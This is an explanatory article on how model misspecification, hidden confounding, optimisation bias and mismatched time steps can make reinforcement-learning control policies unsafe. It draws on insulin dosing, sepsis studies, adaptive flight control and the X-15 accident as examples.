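# Model misspecification and unmodelled factors in safe reinforcement learning

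## What a learned control policy assumes about the world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that produces rules for acting over time, called policies. A policy chooses an action based on what the controller can observe about the current situation. A designer supplies a numerical score for outcomes, and an algorithm searches for the policy that collects the highest total score over many successive decisions. Researchers have trained policies to drive vehicles, move legged robots and set drug doses. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm, and it usually establishes those limits inside a model, a simplified description of the system the policy will control. An unmodelled factor affects outcomes in the real system but is absent from the model. Model misspecification means that no setting of the model's parameters matches the real system.

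Insulin dosing is an example of this problem. People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must take it. Too small a dose leaves glucose high, and too large a dose causes hypoglycaemia, which clinicians count from 70 mg/dL down and treat as more serious below 54. An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor, a pump and a control algorithm. Suppose a learned policy replaces the algorithm. Every few minutes, it sets the next dose using the latest glucose readings, the insulin already delivered and any meals the wearer has entered, but it has no information about exercise.

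That gap is realistic. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* (Victoria-Montesinos, Llopis-Alonso and colleagues, 2026) reports that current systems still depend on the wearer to count carbohydrates, announce meals and switch on an exercise setting. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes* (Deichmann, Bachmann and colleagues, 2021) explains that exercise raises the body's demand for glucose and changes its sensitivity to insulin. A healthy pancreas cuts its insulin output when exercise begins, but a pump cannot take back insulin already under the skin, which keeps working for hours.

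*Hypoglycemia incidence and behavioural adjustments during free‐living unstructured physical activity* (Joubert, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) reports on 954 sessions of everyday exercise by 86 French adults who used commercial systems. Hypoglycaemia occurred in 191 sessions. In the sessions with sensor data, the share of time below 70 mg/dL rose from 1% in the two hours before exercise to 6% during it. The participants had received advice on exercise and raised their glucose target in roughly three out of four sessions, though often too late. The systems did not use policies trained by reinforcement learning, so the figures measure how hard everyday exercise is for any controller to handle.

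### The decision process

The standard formal description is the Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build it from six parts:

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, d_0, T, r, \gamma).$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the system can be in, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the controller can take, and $d_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state. The other parts are easiest to understand alongside the insulin case.

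| Term | Symbol | In the insulin case |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s_t$ | Glucose readings, active insulin and recent meals at time $t$ |
| Action | $a_t$ | The next insulin dose |
| Transition model | $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ | The probability of each possible next state after that dose |
| Reward | $r(s_t, a_t)$ | A score, high with glucose in range and strongly negative with glucose low |
| Discount factor | $\gamma$, from 0 to 1 | The weight of later rewards relative to immediate ones |
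| Policy | $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ | The dosing rule, written as a probability for each dose |

The value of a policy from a given state is the total discounted reward that it collects on average when it starts there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t} r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \quad s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

$H$ is the number of steps, which may be infinite. Averaging $V^{\pi}$ over the starting states gives the quantity that training tries to maximise.

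The discount factor affects how much insulin's delayed effects influence the choice of dose. With five-minute steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, low blood glucose four hours after a dose keeps about 62% of its weight in the discounted sum of rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it keeps less than 1%, so the algorithm will pick doses almost as if insulin stopped working within the hour.

For an infinite horizon, value also obeys a recursion:

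$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\big]\Big].$$

The transition model $T$ is used here at every step, so an error in it affects the value of the current state and every state before it. The designer chooses $r$ and $\gamma$, but $T$ describes the patient's body and can be wrong. Some algorithms estimate values directly from experience without modelling $T$, but they still depend on the transitions that produced that experience.

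### The Markov assumption

Writing the transition model as $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ already commits the designer to something. It says that the current state and action suffice to predict what follows, and that the earlier past adds nothing:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t).$$

This is the Markov assumption, and whether it holds depends on what the designer puts into the state. A state with only a glucose reading would violate it badly, because an insulin dose given an hour ago is still acting, so designers add an estimate of active insulin. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give their simulated dosing policies a vector of 14 quantities derived from glucose readings, active insulin and meal history.

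Exercise breaks the assumption even for a state of that kind. Suppose the records are identical on two evenings, with glucose steady at 120 mg/dL, one unit of insulin active and the last meal three hours ago, but the wearer has been reading on one evening and has just returned from a long bicycle ride on the other. Over the next hour, the same small dose lowers her glucose by 20 mg/dL after reading and by 60 after the ride. If one such evening in ten follows a ride, a model that predicts the average will forecast a fall of 24, to a comfortable 96, but after the ride her glucose will drop to 60. A model that predicts the full range of outcomes would include the one-in-ten chance of a low, but the recorded state has no information that distinguishes the two evenings. The effects of exercise also continue after it ends. Joubert and colleagues found 5% of time below 70 mg/dL in the three hours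 after exercise, and clinicians worry about delayed lows overnight.

The usual remedy is to model the controller as seeing only part of the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the true state $s_t$ is hidden and produces an observation $o_t$ with probability $E(o_t \mid s_t)$. Different states can produce the same observation, as *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) points out, so the controller uses the history of observations and actions to compute a probability distribution over states, called the belief. A policy that acts on the belief can respond to a ride that nobody reported, provided the ride affects the readings.

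*DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a controller inferring hidden causes in a simulator, with one success and one failure. The controller is a language model that operates a simulated insulin pump without being told about meals, exercise or illness. In one episode, a woman skips two meals and exercises repeatedly. The controller detects that her glucose is falling with little insulin active, identifies unreported exercise as a possible cause, gives carbohydrate and cuts the background insulin dose. Her glucose is below 70 mg/dL for 2.55% of the time, compared with 6.13% under OpenAPS, an open-source rule-based controller. In another episode, the tube that delivers insulin keeps leaking. The controller repeatedly attributes the problem to unreported food or changed insulin needs. It replaces the tubing once, but when the leak returns it keeps requesting insulin. Glucose stays in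 the target band for 11% of the time, compared with 45% under OpenAPS. These are single episodes that Li and colleagues picked as illustrations, but they show that hidden causes are hard to identify because a leak and an unrecorded meal both look like insulin that is not working.

A further limit, more important for safety, is that a belief spreads probability only over the states that the model contains. A long enough history may reveal exercise that is in the model but unobserved. But if no state in the model represents exercise, Bayes' rule gives it zero probability whatever the readings are, and the calculation attributes the fall in glucose to something else.

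### Where the experience comes from

A policy can learn by trial on the real system, repeatedly acting, observing the result and adjusting. Of the usual ways to learn a policy, only this one exposes it to every factor in the real system, recorded or not, but a policy that doses insulin would learn about the effect of exercise by making a patient hypoglycaemic. Levine and colleagues call this kind of interaction impractical where collecting data is expensive or dangerous, and they give healthcare as an example of both.

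A policy trained in a simulator can make a million dosing errors without hurting anyone. But it learns only about the factors that the simulator's builders wrote into the equations. If they left out exercise, the policy can't learn to account for it, however long it trains in the simulator. Robotics engineers call the resulting loss of performance on real machines the simulation-to-reality gap.

Offline reinforcement learning uses recorded decisions and tries no new actions. Clinicians or an existing device made those decisions. The rule they followed is called the behaviour policy, and it is usually unwritten. Levine and colleagues distinguish offline learning from ordinary off-policy learning, which also reuses old data but keeps adding experience from each new version of the policy. An offline learner never gets this new experience to correct its errors. Its records do come from real patients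 whose exercise affected their glucose, so the data include the effect of exercise but don't label it.

The routes can also be combined. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022) tested offline methods on the 30 virtual patients of a widely used simulator. Time in the healthy glucose range rose from 61.6% under the strongest baseline to 65.3%. The offline methods used less than a tenth of the training samples that trial-and-error learning needed to become stable. The test cannot show how the policies would perform when factors missing from the simulator matter, because the test patients come from the same simulator.

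### Three kinds of ignorance

A deliberately crude model of glucose helps to separate the ways in which a prediction can go wrong. Let $G$ be glucose, $C$ carbohydrate eaten, $I$ insulin and $E$ exercise, and suppose the truth is

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \alpha C_t - \beta I_t - \kappa E_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

The term $\varepsilon_t$ is random. Even someone who knew every coefficient could not predict it, and collecting more data improves the estimate of its spread but does not reduce the spread itself.

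The coefficient $\beta$, the strength of insulin in this particular person, is an unknown parameter in a correct model, so more data does help here. The error of a well-behaved estimate falls with the square root of the number of independent observations, so a hundred times the data gives a tenth of the error. Li and colleagues report a result that looks like this kind of learning. They scored their controller over a week on a combination of time in range, time spent low and variability. Its score rose from 71.1 to 74.4 out of 100 when it stored notes on a simulated patient from one day to the next, and to 78.7 when it also reviewed each day and planned the following one. The size of the gain is uncertain because they ran each of the six configurations only once.

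Without the term $\kappa E_t$, the model's structure is wrong, and no choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ will make it right. If exercise is independent of meals and doses, the missing term shows up in the fitted model partly as a constant error and partly as noise that looks random. But it often isn't independent. For example, if a wearer takes less insulin before a run, small doses coincide with steep falls in glucose, and the fitted $\beta$ comes out too low. Exercise is then a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the actions in the data and their outcomes. More records of the same kind narrow the error bars around this estimate but do not correct it.

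Adding a different kind of data can help much more than making decisions more often. Li and colleagues compared the two in simulated scenarios, one with a leaking infusion site and one with exercise. Deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours, using only device readings, added 10.5 points in the leak scenario and 3.7 in the exercise scenario. Providing meal reports and free-text descriptions of events, with decisions kept hourly, added 43.2 and 15.7 points. Meal reports supplied 14 of the 16 points in the exercise scenario but only 5 of the 43 in the leak scenario, where nearly all the gain came from the free text. It would have been hard to guess beforehand which missing information mattered most. Each figure rests on one run per condition, but differences of 40 points are unlikely to be noise.

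Engineers sometimes use other names for these cases. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) divides them into known knowns, such as Newtonian physics, known unknowns, such as noise with unknown mean and variance, and unknown unknowns. The second category combines randomness with unknown parameters. When judging a policy, it is better to separate the two, because further measurement can reduce only the uncertainty about the parameters.

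### Why experience may not reveal a factor

Wrong structure would be a smaller problem if experience reliably exposed it. There are four reasons why it may not.

1. Nobody recorded the factor. A pump's log contains glucose readings and doses, and a morning run leaves no entry in it.
2. The factor never varied in the data. If everyone in the records used the same insulin formulation, the records cannot show how a faster-acting one would behave.
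3. The factor is too rare to appear. A vehicle policy can train on months of driving without once meeting freezing rain, which Mao and colleagues cite as an unpredictable condition of this kind.
4. The factor arises only once the new policy acts. Moser, Zaharieva and colleagues (2024), in *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, describe how a snack before exercise raises glucose and an automated controller responds with extra insulin just as activity begins; records from people on fixed background doses contain no such response.

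These problems have different remedies. An activity sensor would record the run in the log, and a study that included several insulin formulations would supply the missing variation. More of the same driving would eventually include freezing rain, but that could take a long time. If a condition occurs on average once in 10,000 hours, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 hours of driving won't include it. The extra insulin after a snack shows up only when somebody runs the policy, either on patients or in a simulator that includes both the snack and the exercise.

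Published studies often do not mention the assumptions their methods depend on. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 studies that estimated treatment effects or treatment rules in intensive care, 31 of them with reinforcement learning. Such estimates require data on every confounder. They also require positivity, which means that each group of comparable patients includes some who received the treatment and some who did not. Of the 79 studies, 25 did not mention the requirement about confounders and 54 did not mention positivity. These omissions were more common in the reinforcement learning studies. An unmentioned assumption may still hold, but readers of those studies cannot judge whether it does.

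### What "safe" means

A policy is safe, in the sense used here, when it keeps the probability or the expected amount of a specified harm below a limit. In symbols, the designer requires either

$$P(\text{harm occurs within } H \text{ steps}) \le \delta \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d,$$

where $c$ is a cost that counts the harm, such as minutes below 70 mg/dL, and $\delta$ and $d$ are the limits. Kwon and colleagues use the expected-cost form, the usual one in constrained decision processes. Mao and colleagues ask for more, namely that the system never leave a defined set of safe states.

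Ignoring the discount, an average limit of 15 minutes a day below 70 mg/dL allows 15 minutes every day, but it also allows nineteen days with no hypoglycaemia followed by one with five hours of it. The limit also covers only the specified harm. In the leaking-tube episode, the simulated patient spent no time below 70 mg/dL, so the controller was safe by that measure, even though her glucose was too high for most of three days.

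Both inequalities also depend on a transition model, which determines the probability and the expectation. A policy that meets its limit under the training model is therefore known to meet it only for the patients that model describes. Kwon and colleagues trained policies with eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms and tested them on simulated patients absent from training. Policies that had satisfied their constraints in training frequently violated safety requirements on the new patients. These patients differed in physiological parameters that the policies could not observe, such as insulin sensitivity, but the equations kept the same form. Changing the parameters was therefore enough to cause violations, even with no factor omitted from the model.

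## How an omitted factor makes a policy unsafe

Changed parameters make a policy's predictions less accurate. A missing factor can be worse, because it can make the more harmful of two actions look better. Hidden confounding has this effect even in records that look normal.

### Hidden confounding

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients with an infection, 1,000 are severely ill and 1,000 are mildly ill. A drug lowers the death rate from 50% to 45% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones, so it saves five lives per hundred patients treated in either group. Clinicians judge severity at the bedside and give the drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones, but nobody records severity.

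| | Treated | Deaths with the drug | Untreated | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 360 (45%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Mild | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All patients, as recorded | 1,000 | 370 (37%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

A learning algorithm gets only the bottom row, in which the drug appears to double the risk of death. It learns a policy of never giving the drug, with a predicted death rate of 18%. When a hospital applies that policy to all 2,000 patients, 600 of them (30%) die. If the hospital had treated everyone, 500 (25%) would have died. Under the clinicians' own decisions, 550 died, so the learned policy leads to 50 more deaths than the clinicians' decisions did.

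The error comes from averaging over the wrong mix of patients. If $u$ is severity and $a$ is the treatment choice, the recorded death rate is

$$P(\text{death} \mid a) = \sum_u P(\text{death} \mid a, u)\, P(u \mid a),$$

which weights each severity group by its share among the patients who received $a$. Four in five treated patients were severe. A policy that gives $a$ to everyone needs the weights $P(u)$, which are one half each, and with those weights the death rates come out at 25% with the drug and 30% without it.

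Recording a rough substitute for severity removes only part of the drug's apparent harm. Suppose the record contains a blood test that classifies severity correctly in 80% of patients, while clinicians still act on the true severity. Among patients who test severe, 42.6% die with the drug and 30% without it. Among those who test mild, the figures are 25% and 12.4%. The apparent harm shrinks from 19 percentage points to about 12.6 in each group. Even with a test that is right 95% of the time, the drug still appears to raise mortality by 1.4 points.

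### Two worlds with the same records

Now suppose that severity has no bearing on this infection and the drug is toxic, raising every patient's risk of death from 18% to 37%. The clinicians don't know this, and they treat half of their patients at random. Of 1,000 treated patients, 370 die, and of 1,000 untreated patients, 180 die.

In both worlds, 18.5% of patients take the drug and die, 31.5% take it and survive, 9% go without it and die, and 41% go without it and survive. Any set of such records is therefore as probable in one world as in the other, and someone who began by thinking the two worlds equally likely should still think so after seeing ten million patients. Statisticians call this observational equivalence. The right decisions are still opposite, because treating everyone instead of no one lowers the death rate from 30% to 25% where the drug helps and raises it from 18% to 37%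 where it harms.

More data can make a wrong estimate look more certain. If the drug really helps, the apparent 19-point harm has the wrong sign, but its 95% confidence interval still narrows from about 4 points either way with 2,000 records to about 0.4 with 200,000.

Settling the matter requires information from outside the records. If clinicians started recording severity, the two groups would separate in one world but not in the other. A trial that assigned the drug by coin toss would find death rates of 25% against 30% in one world, and 37% against 18% in the other. Analysts can also calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a conclusion, but this does not show whether such a factor exists, and the calculation is harder when a factor distorts the recorded rewards.

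Q-learning is a family of algorithms that estimate the value of each action in each situation. *Modified interactive Q-learning for attenuating the impact of model misspecification* (Zhang, Vock and colleagues, 2023) states an assumption of Q-learning that fails here: given the recorded history, the choice of treatment must be independent of how the patient would have fared under each option. Random assignment guarantees this independence, but it does not protect against every omission. The paper uses a trial that aimed to reduce binge drinking among first-year college students. The investigators randomised students to an early or late preventive programme, and later randomised the heavy drinkers among them to an automated email or an invitation to online coaching.

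Q-learning works backwards through such a sequence. It models the final outcome from everything known at the second decision, then uses the outcome predicted under the best second decision to learn the first one. Suppose the early programme helps some students more than others. Analysts often leave that difference out of the second-stage model, partly to avoid overfitting and partly because the second decision doesn't depend on it. The omission biases the prediction that the algorithm carries back to the first stage, and therefore the rule for choosing between early and late. This can happen even with flawless randomisation, because the model has the wrong form.

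### Model exploitation

Optimisation adds a bias of its own. A learning algorithm compares many policies inside a model and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. That prediction is the true value plus an error,

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = V(\pi) + e(\pi),$$

so a policy can win because it is good or because the model happens to be wrong in its favour. Suppose 100 policies are equally good, and the model's error for each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of one point. The model is right on average about every policy. Yet the highest of the 100 predictions will exceed the truth by about 2.5 points on average, and with 10,000 policies the excess is about 3.9. A more thorough search therefore produces a more misleading winner. Researchers call this model exploitation.

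The errors of real models are rarely independent or evenly spread. They tend to be largest where data were scarce, and a search over all possible actions will reach those regions. For example, a glucose simulator might be accurate for insulin doses of up to 5 units, the range in its calibration data, but wrongly show larger doses wearing off within an hour. Engineers who tested it with ordinary doses would find no error. In the simulator, 12 units would flatten the peak after a meal without causing low glucose later, so a policy optimised there would recommend that dose. If the simulator had instead overstated the danger of large doses, the policy would have avoided them, and at worst the patient would have lost a little glucose control.

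This asymmetry makes a model's average accuracy a poor guide to safety. Engineers who audit a learned simulator, such as one for a legged robot, need to compare it with the real machine in the situations the optimised policy reaches, which may be very different from those in the training data.

### How small errors accumulate

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits the damage that an error in the transition model can do. Let $T$ be the true transition model and $\hat{T}$ the learned one. Suppose that for every state and action, the two models never disagree by more than $\epsilon$ about the probability of any set of next states. Let each reward lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, so that no policy can be worth more than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Then for any fixed policy,

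$$\left|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat{V}^{\pi}(s)\right| \le \frac{\gamma\, \epsilon\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof takes a few lines. Write the recursion for value once with $T$ and once with $\hat{T}$, and subtract. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

$$V^{\pi}(s) - \hat{V}^{\pi}(s) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{s'} (T - \hat{T})(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s') + \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\left(V^{\pi}(s') - \hat{V}^{\pi}(s')\right)\right].$$

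The sum containing $T - \hat{T}$ is the error from mispredicting one step, and it cannot exceed $\epsilon$ times the largest possible value. The other sum is the value error one step later. If $\Delta$ is the largest value error in any state, then $\Delta \le \gamma \epsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma) + \gamma \Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the bound. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because a single mispredicted step can affect all later rewards, and the other because the model can be wrong at many steps.

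With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $99 R_{\max}$ and the largest possible value is $100 R_{\max}$, so a 1% transition error leaves almost no guarantee. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the same error gives a bound of $0.9 R_{\max}$ out of a possible $10 R_{\max}$. Reducing the bound to 1% of the largest value at $\gamma = 0.99$ would require a transition error of about 0.01%.

This is a worst case, but an ordinary failure can come within about a factor of two of it. Suppose a model predicts that a machine will earn $R_{\max}$ at every step forever, which is worth $100 R_{\max}$ with a discount factor of 0.99. In reality, the machine has a 1% chance at each step of breaking down permanently and earning nothing more. Its true value is $R_{\max}/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99)$, or about $50 R_{\max}$. An error of one percentage point in the breakdown probability at each step therefore makes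 the predicted value about twice the true value.

The lemma also covers safety limits, with the cost $c$ in place of the reward. A policy that meets its cost limit in the model may exceed it in reality by up to the lemma's bound. Nobody knows $\epsilon$ in practice, because it is the largest error over all states and actions, including actions absent from the data. Under hidden confounding, the estimates are biased even for actions that are well recorded. For the untreated patients above, the estimated death rate was 18% and the true rate under the new policy was 30%, an error of 0.12 that more records would not reduce.

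### Feedback and fast dynamics

In a feedback loop, the controller's behaviour can determine how wrong the model is. Every physical system responds to a push with some lag. When a controller pushes back and forth at a regular rate, the response trails by a fraction of a cycle, and that fraction grows as the rate increases. Engineers measure this lag in degrees, with 360 to a cycle. When a correction arrives 180 degrees late, the error has changed sign, so the correction adds to the error instead of cancelling it. If the loop also amplifies the signal at that frequency, the oscillation grows with every pass.

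Simplified models usually leave out the fastest parts of a system. These parts hardly matter when the system operates slowly, so gentle tests don't reveal them. Raising the gain, which is how strongly the controller responds to a given error, makes them matter.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, built a counterexample around this effect. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains during operation, and by the late 1970s theorists had proved that several such designs were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew a structural property of the system, roughly how many fast-responding parts it had. Rohrs and colleagues simulated a system that violated the assumption:

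$$y = \frac{2}{s+1} \cdot \frac{229}{s^2 + 30s + 229}\, u.$$

Here $u$ is the control input, $y$ is the output, and $s$ is the Laplace variable, used to describe how a system responds at different speeds. The designer's model contains only $2/(s+1)$, which responds over about a second. The omitted fraction responds about fifteen times faster. For a steady input, it equals 1 and has no effect.

The controller computes $u = k_y y + k_r r$, where $r$ is the command, and adjusts the gains $k_y$ and $k_r$ to make the output $y$ follow a chosen reference response. In the designer's model, the lag never exceeds 90 degrees, and the loop is stable for every negative $k_y$. In the full system, the lag reaches 180 degrees at 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half cycles a second. If the gains are held constant, the full equations imply that the loop becomes unstable once $k_y$ falls below about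 −17. The simulations started at −0.65, well inside the stable region.

| Command $r(t)$ | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85 \sin 16.1t$ | None | Oscillation and gains grow, then instability |
| $0.3 + 2.0 \sin 8t$ | None | No instability |
| $2.0$ | $0.5 \sin 16.1t$ | Instability |
| $2.0$ | $0.5 \sin 8t$ | Output settles into a steady oscillation while a gain drifts, then instability |
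| $0$ | $3.0$, constant | Output settles with a lasting error while a gain drifts, then instability |

The two runs in which the output settled are the most worrying for anyone who has to approve such a controller, because a tester who watched only the output and stopped early would have recorded a success. The adaptation rule changes each gain at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by the signal that the gain acts on. If the model is right and nothing disturbs the system, the error dies away and the gains stop moving. A lasting disturbance prevents the error from dying away. When the error and the signal oscillate at the same frequency, their product generally has a nonzero average, so the gain keeps drifting in one direction. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure varies inversely with the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, so halving that disturbance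 makes the failure take four times as long.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. Their 1983 paper also corrected errors in simulations they had presented the year before. When Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) republished the work in a control engineering journal, the editor noted that it had "spurred much discussion" and added a commentary by Karl Åström, a leading researcher in the field. The counterexample refuted the claim that the stability proofs carried over to real machines, but left open whether a better adaptive design could avoid the problem. It applies most directly to learned policies that keep updating in use. A policy with fixed parameters cannot drift in this way, but it can still apply strong control at a frequency where the real system lags more than its model.

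### The X-15 accident

Adaptive control had already been involved in a fatal accident. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. Only one of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, explains how it worked. The controller monitored its own output at the frequencies where its designers expected instability. It cut the gains when oscillation appeared and raised them when there was none, keeping them as high as stability allowed. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains.

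On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the wingtip began to arc, and the arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights. He switched his main attitude display to a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and the aircraft began a slow drift in yaw. Ground controllers told him several times that he was in good shape. Shortly after his peak altitude he took manual control of the small thrusters that steer the aircraft in thin air, but did not disengage the MH-96, although the procedure required him to. Less than a minute later he reported a spin.

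The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. Seventeen seconds after that the aircraft began to break up.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction to the loads from this oscillation. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate when its gains were near their maximum, and disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. In their account, however, the electrical disturbance started the sequence, not the controller, and the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. They also blame the two-mode display, which Adams seems to have read as if it were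 in its normal mode, and the lack of any backup source of reliable information at high altitude. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise trace the loss of control to combined failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, which also affected the pilot's decisions.

Dydek and colleagues attribute more of the accident to the controller. They simulated the aircraft with its MH-96 controller and cut the effectiveness of the right wing's control surface by 80% after 80 seconds. The simulated aircraft drifted off heading, departed from its path near the peak and entered a spin from which it did not recover. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same fault, and they conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with it.

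The simulation does not fully support that conclusion. Dydek and colleagues assumed the 80% loss to represent the electrical disturbance, and they had no recorded flight data from the crash to check it against. Their replacement controller also includes an explicit term for lost effectiveness, so they tested it on a type of fault that its designers had modelled.

Nobody had allowed for the arcing probe, however. Management had not required environmental tests of experimental equipment, which it did not class as critical to flight. Better control theory could have removed the final oscillation, but it would not have led anyone to test the probe. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control, so there are no other such accidents from which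 to judge how often these causes combine.

### Time steps that do not match decisions

An analyst can also misspecify the model while preparing the data. Clinicians respond to events at irregular intervals, from minutes to hours, but a standard Markov decision process has evenly spaced steps. Most studies that learn treatment policies from hospital records therefore average the data into fixed windows, typically of four hours. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) tested how this affects a policy at deployment.

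Averaging doses over a time window creates a record of treatments that never took place. Suppose a pump delivers insulin at 3 units an hour for 20 minutes and then stops for 100 minutes. Averaged over two hours, this becomes a steady 0.5 units an hour. The total is the same, but the model attributes the effect of a short burst to a gentle infusion. Averaging can also reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. In one simulated patient, a sharp increase in insulin followed a meal, but after averaging it appeared to precede the meal.

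Frost and colleagues used two simulated environments. One was LavaGap, a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal without touching lava. The other was the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, with 18 virtual patients for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing. In the diabetes simulator each decision about the insulin rate held for a random period of between 10 minutes and two hours. A moderately good policy generated the records, which the researchers prepared in three ways:

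- They left the records unprocessed, with the true interval after each decision.
- They interpolated them, so that a rate held for an hour counted as six separate ten-minute decisions.
- They binned them, averaging over two or four hours in the diabetes data and keeping every second step in LavaGap.

For the unprocessed records, they used a semi-Markov decision process, whose transition model, $T(s_{k+1}, \Delta t \mid s_k, a_k)$, predicts both the next state and the waiting time, and whose discount depends on elapsed time. They then trained two offline reinforcement learning algorithms and an imitation method 50 times each on each version, and ran the resulting policies in the live simulators.

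In LavaGap, only agents trained on unprocessed records improved on the policy that produced the data, and binning gave the worst results. In the diabetes simulator, both reinforcement learning algorithms clearly beat the original policy when trained on unprocessed records. Results were worse with interpolation, worse still with two-hour bins, and worst with four-hour bins. Interpolated records contain every true measurement, so lost detail cannot explain their poor result. Frost and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on them learns to dose as if it could revise the dose every ten minutes, and then gives too much or too little when the next chance to adjust comes an hour later.

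They also tested whether offline evaluation would have revealed the problem, using fitted Q-evaluation, a form of off-policy evaluation that estimates a policy's value by repeated regression on the recorded data. Its predictions were reasonably accurate for policies trained on unprocessed or interpolated records. For policies trained on binned records, it predicted improvements of 1.5 to 3 times over the original policy, but in live simulation those policies only matched the original or did worse.

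This is model exploitation in offline data. The algorithms found actions that look good only in the averaged records. The researchers fitted the evaluation model to the same records they used to train the policies, so the evaluation repeated the error, even though its predictions were for patients held back from training.

The size of the effect in hospitals is unknown. Both environments are simulations with few variables, and Frost and colleagues note that averaging may be less of a problem in real records, which have many more measurements per patient. They also did not test importance sampling, another common way to evaluate a policy offline, or treatments chosen from a short list of doses, which many hospital studies use.

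## Finding out what the model leaves out

Frost and colleagues could see the harm done by averaging because they ran each policy in a simulator that kept the true timing. Hospital records don't allow this check, so researchers have to look for missing factors directly, preferably before training. They have tried most parts of this search on policies for treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

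### A procedure for the search

The team first writes down who will use the policy, for which patients and for which decisions. An insulin policy might be limited to adults with type 1 diabetes who wear a particular pump at home and are not pregnant. Each limit removes factors from the search, such as the large changes in insulin needs during pregnancy, but only if someone enforces it.

Next, the team draws a causal diagram with clinicians or operators. An arrow runs from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Besides an arrow from dose to glucose, the insulin diagram would include this route:

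$$\text{dose} \leftarrow \text{planned run} \rightarrow \text{run} \rightarrow \text{glucose}.$$

In the earlier glucose model, insulin looked weaker than it is because the wearer took smaller doses before exercise, and exercise also lowers glucose. Recording either the wearer's plan to run or the run itself would remove that bias, provided the dose doesn't affect whether the wearer runs. An activity sensor is therefore enough to correct the estimated effect of insulin, but it detects a run only after it has started. A controller that has to cut the dose beforehand needs the plan as an input.

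Leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram is also an assumption. Omitting the arrow from the plan to the dose means assuming that people choose their insulin without considering what they will do next, which anyone with diabetes would dispute. People have to raise such objections because different diagrams can produce identical records, and the records alone then can't show which diagram is right.

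Interviews can reveal factors that nobody included in the model. The most useful question is what the decision-maker saw, heard or knew that isn't in the record, and it works best when asked about specific recent cases. Researchers can also ask clinicians to think aloud as they consider a policy's recommendations, as Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues did with 24 intensive care clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023).

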